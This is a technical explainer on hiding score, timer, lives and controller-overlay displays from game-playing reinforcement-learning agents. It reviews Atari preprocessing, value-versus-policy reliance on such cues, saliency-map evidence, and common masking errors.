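# Hiding score, timer and lives displays from game-playing agents, and the evidence that agents rely on them

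## What the score, timer and lives on a game screen tell a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Video games are a standard test, and the agent often receives the same picture a human player sees. That picture usually includes a display region, or HUD (heads-up display), which is a strip or corner showing the score, a timer, the remaining lives, or gauges such as fuel. Researchers who want to find out whether a trained network uses this region, or to prevent it from doing so, can mask the region by cropping it off or painting it a constant colour before the image reaches the network. Whether masking helps or harms depends on what the display reveals and which part of the agent can use it.

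### Learning from pixels

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set a pattern that much later work follows. Its agent played Atari 2600 games in an emulator. At each step, the agent received an image of 210 by 160 pixels and picked one of the game's 4 to 18 actions. The emulator then returned the next image and a numerical reward equal to the change in the game score. The researchers shrank the images and stacked the last four into one input so that the network could detect the direction of motion, because a single image doesn't show whether a ball is going up or down.

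The agent's goal is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point delayed by 100 steps is worth about 0.37 of an immediate point.

An agent's policy turns an observation into a choice of action. Its value function, V, estimates the return to expect from the present state. A related function, Q, estimates the return if the agent takes a particular action first. The difference Q − V is that action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would do on average. Actor-critic methods train a policy network (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic). The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as a learned measuring instrument, with the actor raising the probability of actions that turned out better than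 the critic's estimate. In many implementations, the actor and critic share most of their layers. The deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues has no separate policy. It estimates Q for every action, and the agent takes the action with the largest estimate, apart from occasional random moves for exploration.

### What each part of the display reveals

The score digits show the reward an agent has collected so far. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) defines the score as the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode, which is one playthrough from start to finish. The emulator passes the reward to the learning algorithm separately, so an agent can learn without reading the digits. Masking them leaves the training signal intact, as *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) mentions in passing. The digits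 can also show more than the reward used for learning. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so a 10-point target and a 200-point target counted the same for learning but raised the score on the screen by different amounts.

The score does not inherently carry information about future reward, but it does when the game has a fixed supply of targets, since a high score then means that few remain. It also does when play unfolds the same way each time, since each total then corresponds to a place in the sequence.

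A clock shows the time left, which limits how much reward the agent can still earn. A life counter gives similar information but changes only when the player makes a mistake, and its usefulness depends on when training episodes end. According to Machado and colleagues, the first Atari benchmarks ended an episode when the game was over, whereas the 2015 version of the deep Q-network ended each training episode as soon as the agent lost a life. Under the 2015 rule, the return includes no reward after the next death, so the number of lives left has little effect on it. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) lists two later agents, Rainbow and IQN, that trained under the same rule but were tested on the full game. Machado and colleagues recommend using only the game-over signal to end episodes.

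Some researchers have instead sent the learning algorithm a signal each time a life is lost, without restarting the game. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compared agents with and without this signal and concluded that scores obtained with it cannot validly be compared with scores obtained without it. The signal was separate from the screen image, so the comparison is evidence of how useful the information is, but not of whether a network can read it from a row of icons.

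Gauges differ because a player often has to act on them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the oxygen bar refills only when the agent surfaces, and an agent that can't see the bar has to time its ascent some other way.

### Why a clock is worth more to a value network than to a policy

Suppose a game gives 1 point a second for 60 seconds and shows a clock that counts up from zero. Without discounting, the remaining return is 60 minus the clock reading, so at a reading of 20 it is 40. A value network that has learned this subtraction can predict the remaining return exactly from the clock alone.

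If the same network is used on a level that lasts 90 seconds, the true return is 90 minus the reading, but the network still computes 60 minus the reading, so its estimate is always 30 too low. At a reading of 75, for example, it predicts −15 when 15 points are still to come.

The network still chooses the right action, even though its value estimates are wrong. Suppose that at a reading of 20 a jump would collect a coin worth 5 extra points and standing still would not. On the short level, Q is 45 for the jump and 40 for standing still. On the long level, the true values are 75 and 70, but the network applies its old rule and still gives 45 and 40. Both estimates are too low by 30, so the jump still leads by 5. With discounting, the size of the error would change as the clock runs, but at any one moment the error would still be the same for every action.

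*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives a parallel example of a self-driving car that follows signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. The car uses the direction to decide where to turn. The distance has no influence on that decision, but an observer needs it to predict how long the trip will take.

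*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) provides experimental support. It compares two levels of Ninja, a game in Procgen, which is a benchmark of 16 games with program-generated levels. Both levels open with effectively the same scene, and the correct move in each is to go right. A standard agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50, with a reward of 10 at the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, chosen here for illustration, the opening scene is worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. To predict both values correctly, a network must identify the level and have learned its length. The available cue was the background, which is black in one level and blue in the other.

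When an agent was trained on 200 levels with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used actor-critic method), its value estimate rose almost in a straight line over the course of a Ninja level, as if the agent had a count of the steps remaining. The value estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise this way. That agent predicted value less accurately but did better on unseen levels.

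Raileanu and Fergus conclude that this memorising leads to bad play because the policy and value function share layers, which lets features that serve the value estimate influence the choice of action. They separated the networks and trained the policy network to predict the advantage, which showed no clear dependence on elapsed time. With PPO's score set at 100, their full method reached 163.7 on unseen levels, compared with 152.2 for phasic policy gradient, a rival method that feeds value information back into the policy network. On the training levels, phasic policy gradient was ahead by 144.5 to 132.2. The two methods also differ in other ways, and Raileanu and Fergus concede that they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

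*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how the information held by the actor and critic differs. The researchers trained PPO agents on Procgen with shared and with separate networks, and estimated how much the internal features reveal about which training level the agent is in. The separate critic held 35% more of this information than the shared network, and the separate actor held 20% less. They also prove that the expected drop in return from training levels to new ones has an upper bound that grows with the level information in the actor's features. However, the separate actor's features were 37% more informative about value than the shared network's, close to the separate critic's 41%. A separate actor evidently keeps some information that helps to predict reward, and the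 safer reading is that it discards what identifies the level.

A timer is an even more useful cue than a background colour, because it is always in the same place and changes with the quantity that the value network has to predict. Policies tend to depend on such cues less than value networks do, but there is a known exception. The original Atari emulator is fully deterministic, so each game starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same result. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can then score highly by memorising a sequence of actions. A clock or score matters a great deal to such a policy because it shows how far through the sequence the agent is. The usual safeguard is "sticky actions", under which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* used a repeat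 probability of 0.25.

### When time left is part of the state

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that a policy needs the clock when episodes stop at a fixed step T. The return from step t then contains only the T − t rewards that remain, so two moments with identical images but different amounts of time left are different states, with different values and sometimes different best actions.

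Their smallest example has two positions, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap where the agent loses 1 point at every further step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last possible moment, for a total of 1. An agent with no information about time cannot do this, so its best option is to stay in A and earn nothing.

A second example, which resembles an actual game, has a car stuck in a queue nine slots from its exit. Waiting advances the car one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking advances it with probability 80% but carries a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit. The car should wait while there is plenty of time left and overtake when time is short. A PPO agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to do this. Without that input, PPO settled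 on a fixed mixture of the two actions for each position, and the mixture varied from one training run to the next.

Hiding the timer also makes value estimates less accurate. In the 60-second game, if the clock is masked and nothing else on the screen changes over time, the best a value network can do is predict 30 throughout, the average of the values from 60 down to 0. Pardo and colleagues observed this pattern when agents had to balance a pendulum for up to 1,000 steps. The agent with the time input learned the decline in expected return, while the agent without it learned a constant.

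The effect of hiding a timer depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. Often it is not, and experimenters cut episodes short only to give the agent more varied starting points. In that case, Pardo and colleagues advise against treating the cut-off as a real ending. The learning algorithm should instead add the estimated value of the last state, as though play had continued, and the agent needs no clock. If the game itself ends when the timer reaches zero, hiding the timer removes part of the state. How much this hurts performance will vary. Pardo and colleagues say that agents without time information often do reasonably well when they seldom reach the limit (as with the five-minute cap on Atari episodes), when discounting makes the distant end unimportant, or when something else in the image, such as distance travelled, changes with time.

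### Four claims about reliance

Reliance here means that a network's outputs, or the agent's results, depend on what the display region shows. Discussions of it tend to merge four claims:

- **Salience:** a saliency map, which is a heat map of how strongly each part of the image affects the network's output, lights up over the display region.
- **Output:** changing what the display shows changes the action probabilities or the value estimate.
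- **Reward:** changing what the display shows changes how much reward the agent earns.
- **Transfer:** an agent trained without the display does better on levels it has not met.

Gradient-based saliency maps measure the response to tiny changes in pixel brightness, but changing one legible number to another is a larger change. Other saliency maps are made by blurring or covering a patch of the screen, which produces images that the game never could. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed the literature and found 46 claims about game-playing agents, from 11 papers, that rested on saliency maps. Only 3 of the 46 had additional or more direct experimental evidence. In the paper's experiments, different changes to a displayed score left the saliency pattern much the same while the reward diverged.

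An agent's outputs can change without affecting its reward. The value estimate may change while the policy stays the same, as would happen with the 60-second clock. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey and his co-authors argue that attributing a value function's output to parts of the input explains the function as a predictor and has no bearing on the agent's performance. Even a different action may leave the reward unchanged. At the first junction in the road-sign example, left and right lead to the destination by routes of equal length.

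Tampering tests give even less direct support to the claim that hiding a display helps an agent transfer to new levels. If reward falls after someone alters the timer, the agent may only have been using information the task requires, as in the queue of cars, and would then gain nothing from training without it. Conversely, a display that feeds only the value estimate might distort shared layers during training and so weaken the policy on new levels, even though altering the digits afterwards has no visible effect on play. Evidence for transfer has to come from training a second agent without the display. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) does this with Sonic the Hedgehog and reports a gain on unseen levels.

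### The two-by-two design

Separating these possibilities takes two decisions, each with two settings: whether the display is visible in training, and whether it is visible in testing.

| | Display shown in testing | Display hidden in testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Display shown in training** | Ordinary agent | Test-time masking |
| **Display hidden in training** | Restored display | Training-time masking |

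Comparing the ordinary agent with the same agent under test-time masking is the easiest comparison to run, since it needs no new training, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A network trained with digits in the corner has never received a black rectangle there, and it processes the black as ordinary pixel values, which may have large and arbitrary effects on later layers. Beechey and colleagues note that, for placeholder values in general, nothing teaches the agent to treat them as a sign that something is missing unless its training is changed. A drop in reward may therefore reflect the lost information, the unfamiliar image, or both.

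Image-recognition research gives an idea of how large the second effect can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in each of a large set of photographs with a constant value. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on clean images to 0.5% on the degraded ones. The same architecture reached 63.53% when trained afresh on the degraded images, so missing information cannot explain about 63 of the 76 percentage points lost. A score counter covers far less of the image, so the distortion in a game may be much smaller, but test-time masking alone cannot show how large it is.

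Comparing the ordinary agent with one trained on masked images removes the difficulty, because each agent is tested on the kind of image it was trained on. On the training levels, the difference in reward measures how much the display helps when the masked agent has had the chance to learn to play without it. On unseen levels, the same comparison tests the transfer claim. Researchers can also compute each agent's generalization gap, which is its reward on training levels minus its reward on unseen ones. A smaller gap is an improvement only if reward on the unseen levels has not fallen, since an agent that plays badly on all levels also has a small gap.

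Restoring the display for an agent trained with it masked serves as a control. That agent has learned nothing from the digits, so any drop in performance when they reappear comes from unfamiliarity alone. If the drop is small, but an agent trained with the display visible does much worse when it is masked at test time, reliance on the display becomes the more likely explanation for the larger drop. The control is imperfect because replacing a black patch with digits changes the image differently from covering digits with a black patch. A display intervention, which changes the reading and leaves the rest of the game as it was, keeps the image closer to those the network was trained on. It can still create combinations that never occur in play, such as a high score in the opening second.

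Retraining also has problems. The masked agent is a different network from the ordinary one, so its results are only indirect evidence of what the ordinary one had learned, and training runs vary enough that Hooker and colleagues repeated each one five times. In games, the training data change too, because an agent learns from situations its own play creates. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic influences which situations the actor explores, so masking a clock that the critic mainly uses can change the data the policy learns from.

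The other difficulty is that cues can be redundant. A timer, a score and a scrolling background can all track progress through a level, and an agent trained without one may learn to use another. Hooker and colleagues showed on artificial data that accuracy may hold steady until the last of several interchangeable inputs is removed. An agent trained with the timer hidden may therefore earn the same reward as an ordinary agent, even if the ordinary agent relies heavily on the timer. To detect this, an experimenter would have to mask the cues in combination as well as one at a time.

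## How common preprocessing crops, blanks or keeps the display

Before hiding a score or timer, an experimenter has to know whether the network receives it. Game-playing agents rarely receive the raw screen image. Preprocessing shrinks the image to save computation, usually removes the colour and sometimes cuts off an edge. These changes have unintentionally removed the display from some agents' input.

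### Two ways of shrinking an Atari frame

For the first deep Q-network, in 2013, Mnih and colleagues converted each frame of 210 rows by 160 columns to grey, shrank it to 110 by 84, and cut out an 84 by 84 square that roughly covered the playing area. They cropped the frame because the graphics-processor code they used for the network required square inputs, not to remove the score.

This crop keeps all 84 columns but removes 26 of the 110 rows, which is about 24% of the picture, or some 50 rows of the original screen. The paper gives the size of the square but not its position, so a reader can't tell how the removed rows were split between the top and bottom.

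The 2015 version of the network, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, dropped the crop and shrank the whole frame to 84 by 84 pixels. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adopts the 2015 preprocessing and describes the same step. It scales the frame's height by 0.4 (84/210) and its width by 0.525 (84/160). The display stays in view, but a digit 8 pixels tall and 6 wide shrinks to about 3 by 3. At the 2013 scale, the same digit would be about 4 pixels tall if the crop hadn't removed it.

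A network may be able to distinguish digits made of only nine grey squares, which a person would struggle to read, but this depends partly on how the software shrinks the image. EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game at once, by default averages over the area that each new pixel covers, according to its documentation. A white horizontal stroke one pixel thick on a black background then keeps at most 40% of its brightness, because each new row averages two and a half old ones. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) used bilinear interpolation, which blends the nearest old pixels, for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. That method would have smoothed away the small dot that represents the player in Venture, so for that game the researchers first replaced each 2 by 2 block with its brightest pixel. The same step would help preserve thin, bright score digits.

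Converting to grey can also make a display harder to see. The 2026 paper uses the standard formula, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. Full red (255) and a medium green (130) both become grey level 76, so a red digit on that green background would disappear.

Both conventions are still in use. *Learning To Play Atari Games Using Dueling Q-Learning and Hebbian Plasticity* (2024) crops the playable area to 160 by 160 before shrinking it to 84 by 84. The 2013 procedure shrank the frame before cropping it, but the result is much the same, since 160 original rows correspond to 84 rows at the 2013 scale. The Atari wrapper in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of learning algorithms, resizes frames to 84 by 84, and its documentation lists no cropping step. Two agents that "learn from pixels" may therefore differ in whether they received the score. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep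 Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* reports that its preprocessing removed the score "in most games", but that finding does not apply to agents trained on whole frames.

### Displays that a fixed crop misses

A single crop doesn't work for all Atari games because they don't all keep their displays along the same edge. Seaquest shows the score at the top of the screen and the oxygen bar near the bottom, so a crop that removes the score can easily keep the oxygen bar. Enduro, a racing game, has its dashboard at the bottom, so trimming only the top leaves it intact.

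In other games the display moves or disappears. John Carmack's company Keen Technologies encountered this while building a robot that plays Atari through a camera. Its *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) report that Berzerk moves its score around and shows different things in its place. A fixed rectangle would therefore miss the score in some frames and cover something else in others. Yars' Revenge shows the score only between levels, so masking it would change very little of what an agent receives during play. The game is a poor test of reliance on the score because a null result would be almost guaranteed.

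### Cropping, painting over and not drawing

Cropping out the display also enlarges the playing area if the cropped and whole frames are both resized to 84 by 84 pixels. With 160 of the 210 rows kept, every object is about 31% taller than in the whole-frame version, so a ball 4 pixels tall covers 2.1 rows instead of 1.6. An agent trained on cropped frames might then score better because it sees the ball in more detail, rather than because the digits are missing.

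Painting a constant colour over the display avoids this problem, because everything else stays where it was and at the same size. seals, a toolkit for testing algorithms that learn rewards or behaviour from data, includes a wrapper that does this for a list of rectangles. In outline, a mask with separate rectangles for each game works as follows (the coordinates are only illustrative):

```
regions = {
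    game_1: [(0, 20, 0, 160)],
    game_2: [(0, 20, 0, 160), (180, 210, 0, 160)],
}

function observation(game):
    frame = screen(game)                   # full size, 210 x 160
    for (top, bottom, left, right) in regions[game]:
        frame[top:bottom, left:right] = 0  # paint black
    return resize(grey(frame), 84, 84)
```

The display is usually blanked with black, which isn't always neutral. At the start of an episode there are fewer than four images to stack, so *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* fills the gap with zeros, which the network receives as black. A network trained that way may associate black with the opening steps, which could affect the result when an experimenter adds the mask only at test time.

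The third method is to stop the game from drawing the display. It is the cleanest because it leaves no patch over the scenery behind the digits, but it requires control over the drawing code. An Atari cartridge draws its score as part of the game program, so there is no separate layer to switch off.

OCAtari, a package that tracks the objects on an Atari screen, has an option called `hud`, which is off by default. According to the documentation, it controls whether to include objects from the HUD, such as scores and lives. This refers to the list of tracked objects, so turning the option off may not remove them from the image. The package can also supply ordinary images, at full size or 84 by 84, and an experimenter who uses these should inspect a frame to check that the digits are gone. Other masks built on object tracking keep the objects and blank out the rest, which can remove gauges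 that the agent needs.

### How masks go wrong

The simplest mistake is to draw a rectangle of the wrong size. A box measured in the first second of play, when the score has one or two digits, may be too narrow for the five digits that appear later. The mask then works early in training, when the agent scores little, but leaves some digits visible as the agent improves. Since this happens only at high scores, the visible digits would also indicate that the agent is far into the game.

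Masking a frame after it has been resized causes different errors. EnvPool converts frames to grey and resizes them inside its own compiled code, so a mask that a user adds afterwards acts on an 84 by 84 image, and coordinates measured on the full screen no longer fit. A rectangle over rows 0 to 20 would hide what used to be the top 50 rows, nearly a quarter of the screen. If the rectangle covered rows 180 to 210, it would hide nothing, because the image has only 84 rows. NumPy, the standard array library for Python, raises no error, so the experimenter would unknowingly train an agent on unmasked frames.

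Even with correctly converted coordinates, a mask may leave part of the display visible. A display 21 rows tall shrinks to 8.4 rows, so the ninth row of the small image mixes the display's last row with the playing field. Under area averaging, the display contributes 40% of that row. Rounding the mask down to eight rows leaves the mixed row visible, while rounding up to nine hides a small part of the playing field. Painting over the display in the full-size frame before shrinking it, as in the outline above, avoids this problem.

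A mask may also cover something the agent needs, because objects in some games pass through the strip where the score appears. The Keen Technologies notes mention that the score in Q\*bert disappears when the player's character is at the top, which suggests that the two share part of the screen. Before masking that area, an experimenter should check whether the mask also covers the character. If it does, a drop in reward could come from hiding the character rather than the score.

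Masking one counter can fail if another reveals the same information. Pong displays a score for each side, and the first player to reach 21 wins, so hiding only the agent's score still leaves the opponent's to show how close the game may be to its end. The seals code lists both the score and an enemy ship count as things to mask, because a network could infer the reward from either. Extra frames can also reveal progress. For one phase of training on Montezuma's Revenge, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* added a fifth frame to the network's usual four, showing the moment when the agent last earned a reward. Hiding progress would then require masking the display in that frame too, and even then the scene could reveal which reward the agent had last collected.

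Copies of the image stored outside the main input also need masking. One seals wrapper restarts a game when it ends and stores the final picture in a separate record. Some algorithms use that picture to estimate the value of the last state when a time limit cuts play short. If the mask covers only the main observation, the value network will receive unmasked digits in those cases. Inspecting the arrays that enter the network at the start of a game, late in a good game and after a death would catch most of these errors.

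### Lives reach the learner without passing through the screen

Painting over the life icons removes the count from the picture, but if training ends the episode at each lost life, the learning algorithm still receives a signal for every death. The preprocessing code can read the number of lives directly from the emulator, so masking the image doesn't affect this signal.

The signal works through the number that the network learns to predict. In the deep Q-learning algorithm of Mnih and colleagues, the target for an action is

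y = r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)

if play continues, and simply y = r if the episode ends. Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Suppose an agent loses a life, gets no reward at that moment, and could still expect 40 points from its remaining lives. With γ = 0.99 and episodes that end only at game over, the target is 39.6. If losing a life ends the episode, the target is 0. The second agent learns that death is very costly, whether or not it can see any life icons.

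The choice also changes the effect of masking the icons. If only game over ends the episode, the target might be 39.6 for a death with lives in reserve and 0 for the last death. A network whose input has neither the icons nor any other clue to the remaining lives has to predict something in between. In the same game, hiding the life counter could therefore hurt value estimates if only game over ends the episode, but make almost no difference if every death does.

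Software defaults often determine preprocessing choices. By default, Stable-Baselines3 ends an episode whenever the agent loses a life. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* followed the recommendation of Machado and colleagues and ended episodes at game over or after 108,000 frames (30 minutes of play). Stable-Baselines3 also leaves sticky actions off by default and varies only the start of each game, with up to 30 do-nothing moves. A visible score could therefore still help an agent follow a memorised sequence.

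The seals toolkit goes further by hiding when games end. It gives Atari episodes a constant length and restarts a finished game without telling the algorithm. Its designers wanted to remove information that could reveal the reward, but according to the toolkit's description, most of its Atari environments still show the score. Hiding the score as well requires the masking wrapper. This matters most when a network learns to predict reward from images, and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) recommends removing the score display from Atari games for such tests.

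### Controller overlays in recorded gameplay

Agents that learn from videos of people playing face a similar problem with a different kind of display. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of gameplay from more than 1,000 games. It used behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a human player did in each situation. This requires a record of the player's actions, which most videos lack, so the researchers collected videos in which the player had added an overlay showing these actions, usually a gamepad in a corner of the screen with the pressed buttons lit up.

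To recover the actions, the software first located the gamepad overlay in each video by comparing 25 frames with about 300 controller templates. A network then read the buttons and joystick positions from the cropped overlay. On test recordings with known inputs, it read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames on average. Its joystick readings had an average R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

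Those readings became the answers that the main model had to predict. Magne and colleagues masked the on-screen controller in all the videos because the model could otherwise have copied the answers from the corner of the screen without learning anything about the game. It could not do this in actual play, where there is no overlay. Copying would not have given the model every answer, since it predicts a run of 16 actions from a single frame and the overlay shows only the current input, with a slight delay. It would still have helped a great deal, because players often hold a button down for many frames.

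The controller overlay shows the correct actions, which the model is being trained to predict. A visible score doesn't give a reinforcement-learning agent the correct action, so the case for masking the overlay is much stronger than the case for masking a score or timer. That case doesn't depend on whether a human player would find the overlay useful.

The masking did not cover everything that video creators add to the screen. Magne and colleagues list livestream chats, subscribe prompts and progress trackers among the remaining sources of noise. A progress tracker could act as a clock, although it belongs to the video rather than the game. The model learned to play many games despite this noise, but that result doesn't show whether it used the trackers.

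### Reading the score through a camera

A robot that plays from a real screen gets no reward signal from an emulator, so its builders have to extract the reward from the screen image. Keen Technologies' robot had a camera, an Atari 2600+ console and motors that move the joystick. According to the notes for the company's talk, *Research Directions*, reading the score reliably was the trickiest part of the project. The team wrote several score readers and still worried that they would fail during the public demonstration. The slides describe score and life detection as game-specific and heuristic. The team also dropped some games because their scores were not always visible.

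Accuracy matters because reward is the change in the score. If 1,200 is misread as 7,200 in a single frame, the agent receives 6,000 points it didn't earn and loses them a moment later. Clipping rewards to 1 and −1 would limit this error but not remove it.

Keen's later system, described in *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), avoids reading digits. It replaces the console with a small computer that runs the emulator and displays around the game AprilTags, square black-and-white markers that a camera can identify easily. Four tags mark the corners of the game picture, so the software can correct for the camera's angle and crop to the game. On the right, one tag shows whether the reward is 0, 1 or −1, and another changes with each non-zero reward so that two points in quick succession don't look like one. Using this setup, the agent learned all six games in the experiment,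 with at least four runs per game and no human intervention over about 145 hours.

The crop serves a different purpose from the one in the 2013 Atari work. According to the talk notes, an agent can learn from an uncropped camera image, but it needs to know which part of the image is the screen if what it learns is to carry over when the camera moves. Cropping also keeps the reward tags out of the game image. The game's own score remains visible because it lies inside the area the crop keeps and nothing in the design removes it.

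The agent therefore gets its reward from the tags while the score stays visible in the image, much as in ordinary Atari training. The system resizes the picture to 128 by 128, which shrinks a digit 8 pixels tall to about 5 rows, somewhat easier to make out than in the 84 by 84 format. It then blends each new frame into a running average with a weight of one eighth, so a changed digit takes about six frames, or a fifth of a second, to outweigh the old one. To hide the score from such an agent, an experimenter would have to paint over it after the crop. With the earlier console-based robot, the mask would have to go only on the network's copy of the image, because the score reader read the same digits that the mask would cover.

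## Enduro and Breakout: gradient maps of deep Q-networks

Two early studies used gradient saliency maps to examine agents whose input included the score, and found signs that the networks were using it. Wang, de Freitas and Lanctot (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the racing game Enduro. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, looked at Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, and suggested that the score might explain why agents do badly on Breakout's second screen. Neither study trained an agent with the score hidden.

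### What a gradient map measures

A gradient saliency map gives each pixel the number

Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

where f is one output of the network, such as its value estimate, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The number is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel alone gets slightly brighter or darker. Some papers call this Jacobian saliency, after the Jacobian, the table of all these derivatives. An input of four 84 by 84 frames has 28,224 pixel values, and a single backward pass through the network gives an output's derivative with respect to every one of them. Karen Simonyan and colleagues proposed the method for image classifiers in 2013. Atrey and colleagues, whose survey found little testing behind claims based on saliency maps, credit Wang and colleagues with extending it to reinforcement learning.

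A gradient map can miss a strong dependence because the derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) plot an example in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, from their software version of the Atari console, through which gradients can be computed. The example has a gate with output σ(αz), where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function and α sets how sharply the gate switches. With α = 20 and z = 0.25, the output is 0.993 and the gradient is only 0.13. Moving z to −0.25 drops the output to 0.007, about 15 times the change that the gradient predicts. With α = 6, the gradient at z = 0.25 is higher, at 0.89, but the same move changes the output less.

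Deep Q-networks have a similar problem because they use rectifiers, units that output zero for every negative input. A rectifier that is off passes back a gradient of zero, so it adds nothing to the map even if changing a 3 to an 8 in the score would switch it on.

A gradient map can also make pixels look more important than they are. Suppose two pixels in a score digit always brighten together, and the output has a derivative of +5 for one and −5 for the other. Their effects cancel in every image the game can produce, but both look bright on the map because it shows absolute values. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) developed an alternative that blurs patches of the screen, partly because gradients can pick out changes with no physical meaning.

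Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that this isn't always a problem, but they considered their own plain gradient maps of Breakout and Seaquest agents poorly suited to debugging because they were so noisy. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, gave the most stable results and picked out most features of each game. Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the features in a convolutional layer, did not show Seaquest's oxygen bar, so whether a gauge appears in a map depends partly on the method.

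Julius Adebayo and colleagues had argued that guided backpropagation, which produces the clearer maps, partly reconstructs the input image, as an edge detector would. Score digits have sharp, high-contrast edges, so they could light up in such a map even if the network made little use of them. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this argument in the case of game-playing agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prefers layer-wise relevance propagation because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps. But sharper maps aren't necessarily more accurate, and Maier and colleagues point out that nobody has an independent record of why a deep network produced its output, so there is nothing to check a heat map against.

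### A network with separate streams for value and advantage

A map of an ordinary deep Q-network is also ambiguous because each output combines the value of the current state with the value of taking a particular action there (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*). If the score counter is bright on the map, the digits may affect the choice of action, or they may only shift every action's estimate by the same amount.

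The state value can be far larger than the differences between actions. Wang and colleagues report an average state value of about 15 for a trained single-stream network playing Seaquest, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was roughly 0.04. A cue that moved the state value by 1% would shift the action-value estimates by about 0.15, nearly four times that gap, without necessarily changing which action ranked highest.

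The dueling network separates the two parts. It has three convolutional layers, which detect visual features, followed by two streams that both receive the last layer's output. Each stream has its own layer of 512 units. The value stream ends in one number, V, and the advantage stream ends in one number A for each action. The network then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + (A(s, a) − mean of A(s, a′) over all actions a′)

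Suppose V is 20 and the advantage outputs for steering left, steering right and going straight are 4, 1 and 1. Their mean is 2, so the three Q estimates are 22, 19 and 19. If a change in the score digits raised V to 25 without changing the advantage outputs, the estimates would become 27, 24 and 24, and steering left would still be highest by 3.

Subtracting the mean also makes V equal the average of the Q estimates over the actions, so a gradient map of V shows which inputs affect that average. If the network only added V and A, it could raise V by 10 and lower every A by 10 without changing any Q estimate, so training would not determine how each estimate was divided between V and A.

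### The Enduro maps

Wang and colleagues computed two maps for a trained Enduro agent, one of the absolute gradient of V and one of the absolute gradient of A for the action with the highest advantage. They put the grey game image in the green and blue channels of a colour picture and the map in the red channel, so sensitive areas appear red.

The paper shows maps for two moments in the game. In the first, no car was close ahead, and V was sensitive to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage output was only slightly sensitive to the image because, according to Wang and colleagues, steering hardly matters on an empty road. In the second, a car was directly in front, and the advantage output became sensitive to the scene.

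These results fit the expectation that a progress display is more useful for predicting reward than for choosing an action, but the evidence is thin. It consists of the two printed moments and saliency videos that the researchers posted online. They did not report how often the response to the score occurred or how strong it was compared with the response to the road. They also did not cover the score, change its digits or train a second agent without it.

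The dueling agent played Enduro well, averaging 2,258 points, compared with 1,212 for the earlier single-stream agent and 861 for a human player. Both agents could see the dashboard, so their scores compare network designs and don't show whether the dashboard helped.

One test by Wang and colleagues may have separated the display from its usual context. To check whether agents had merely memorised sequences of actions, they started them from 100 positions taken from a human expert's play in each of the 57 games. The dueling network's median score was 117% of human level from these starts and 152% from ordinary ones. The human's score on the display may have contributed to the drop, but so may the unfamiliar positions, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

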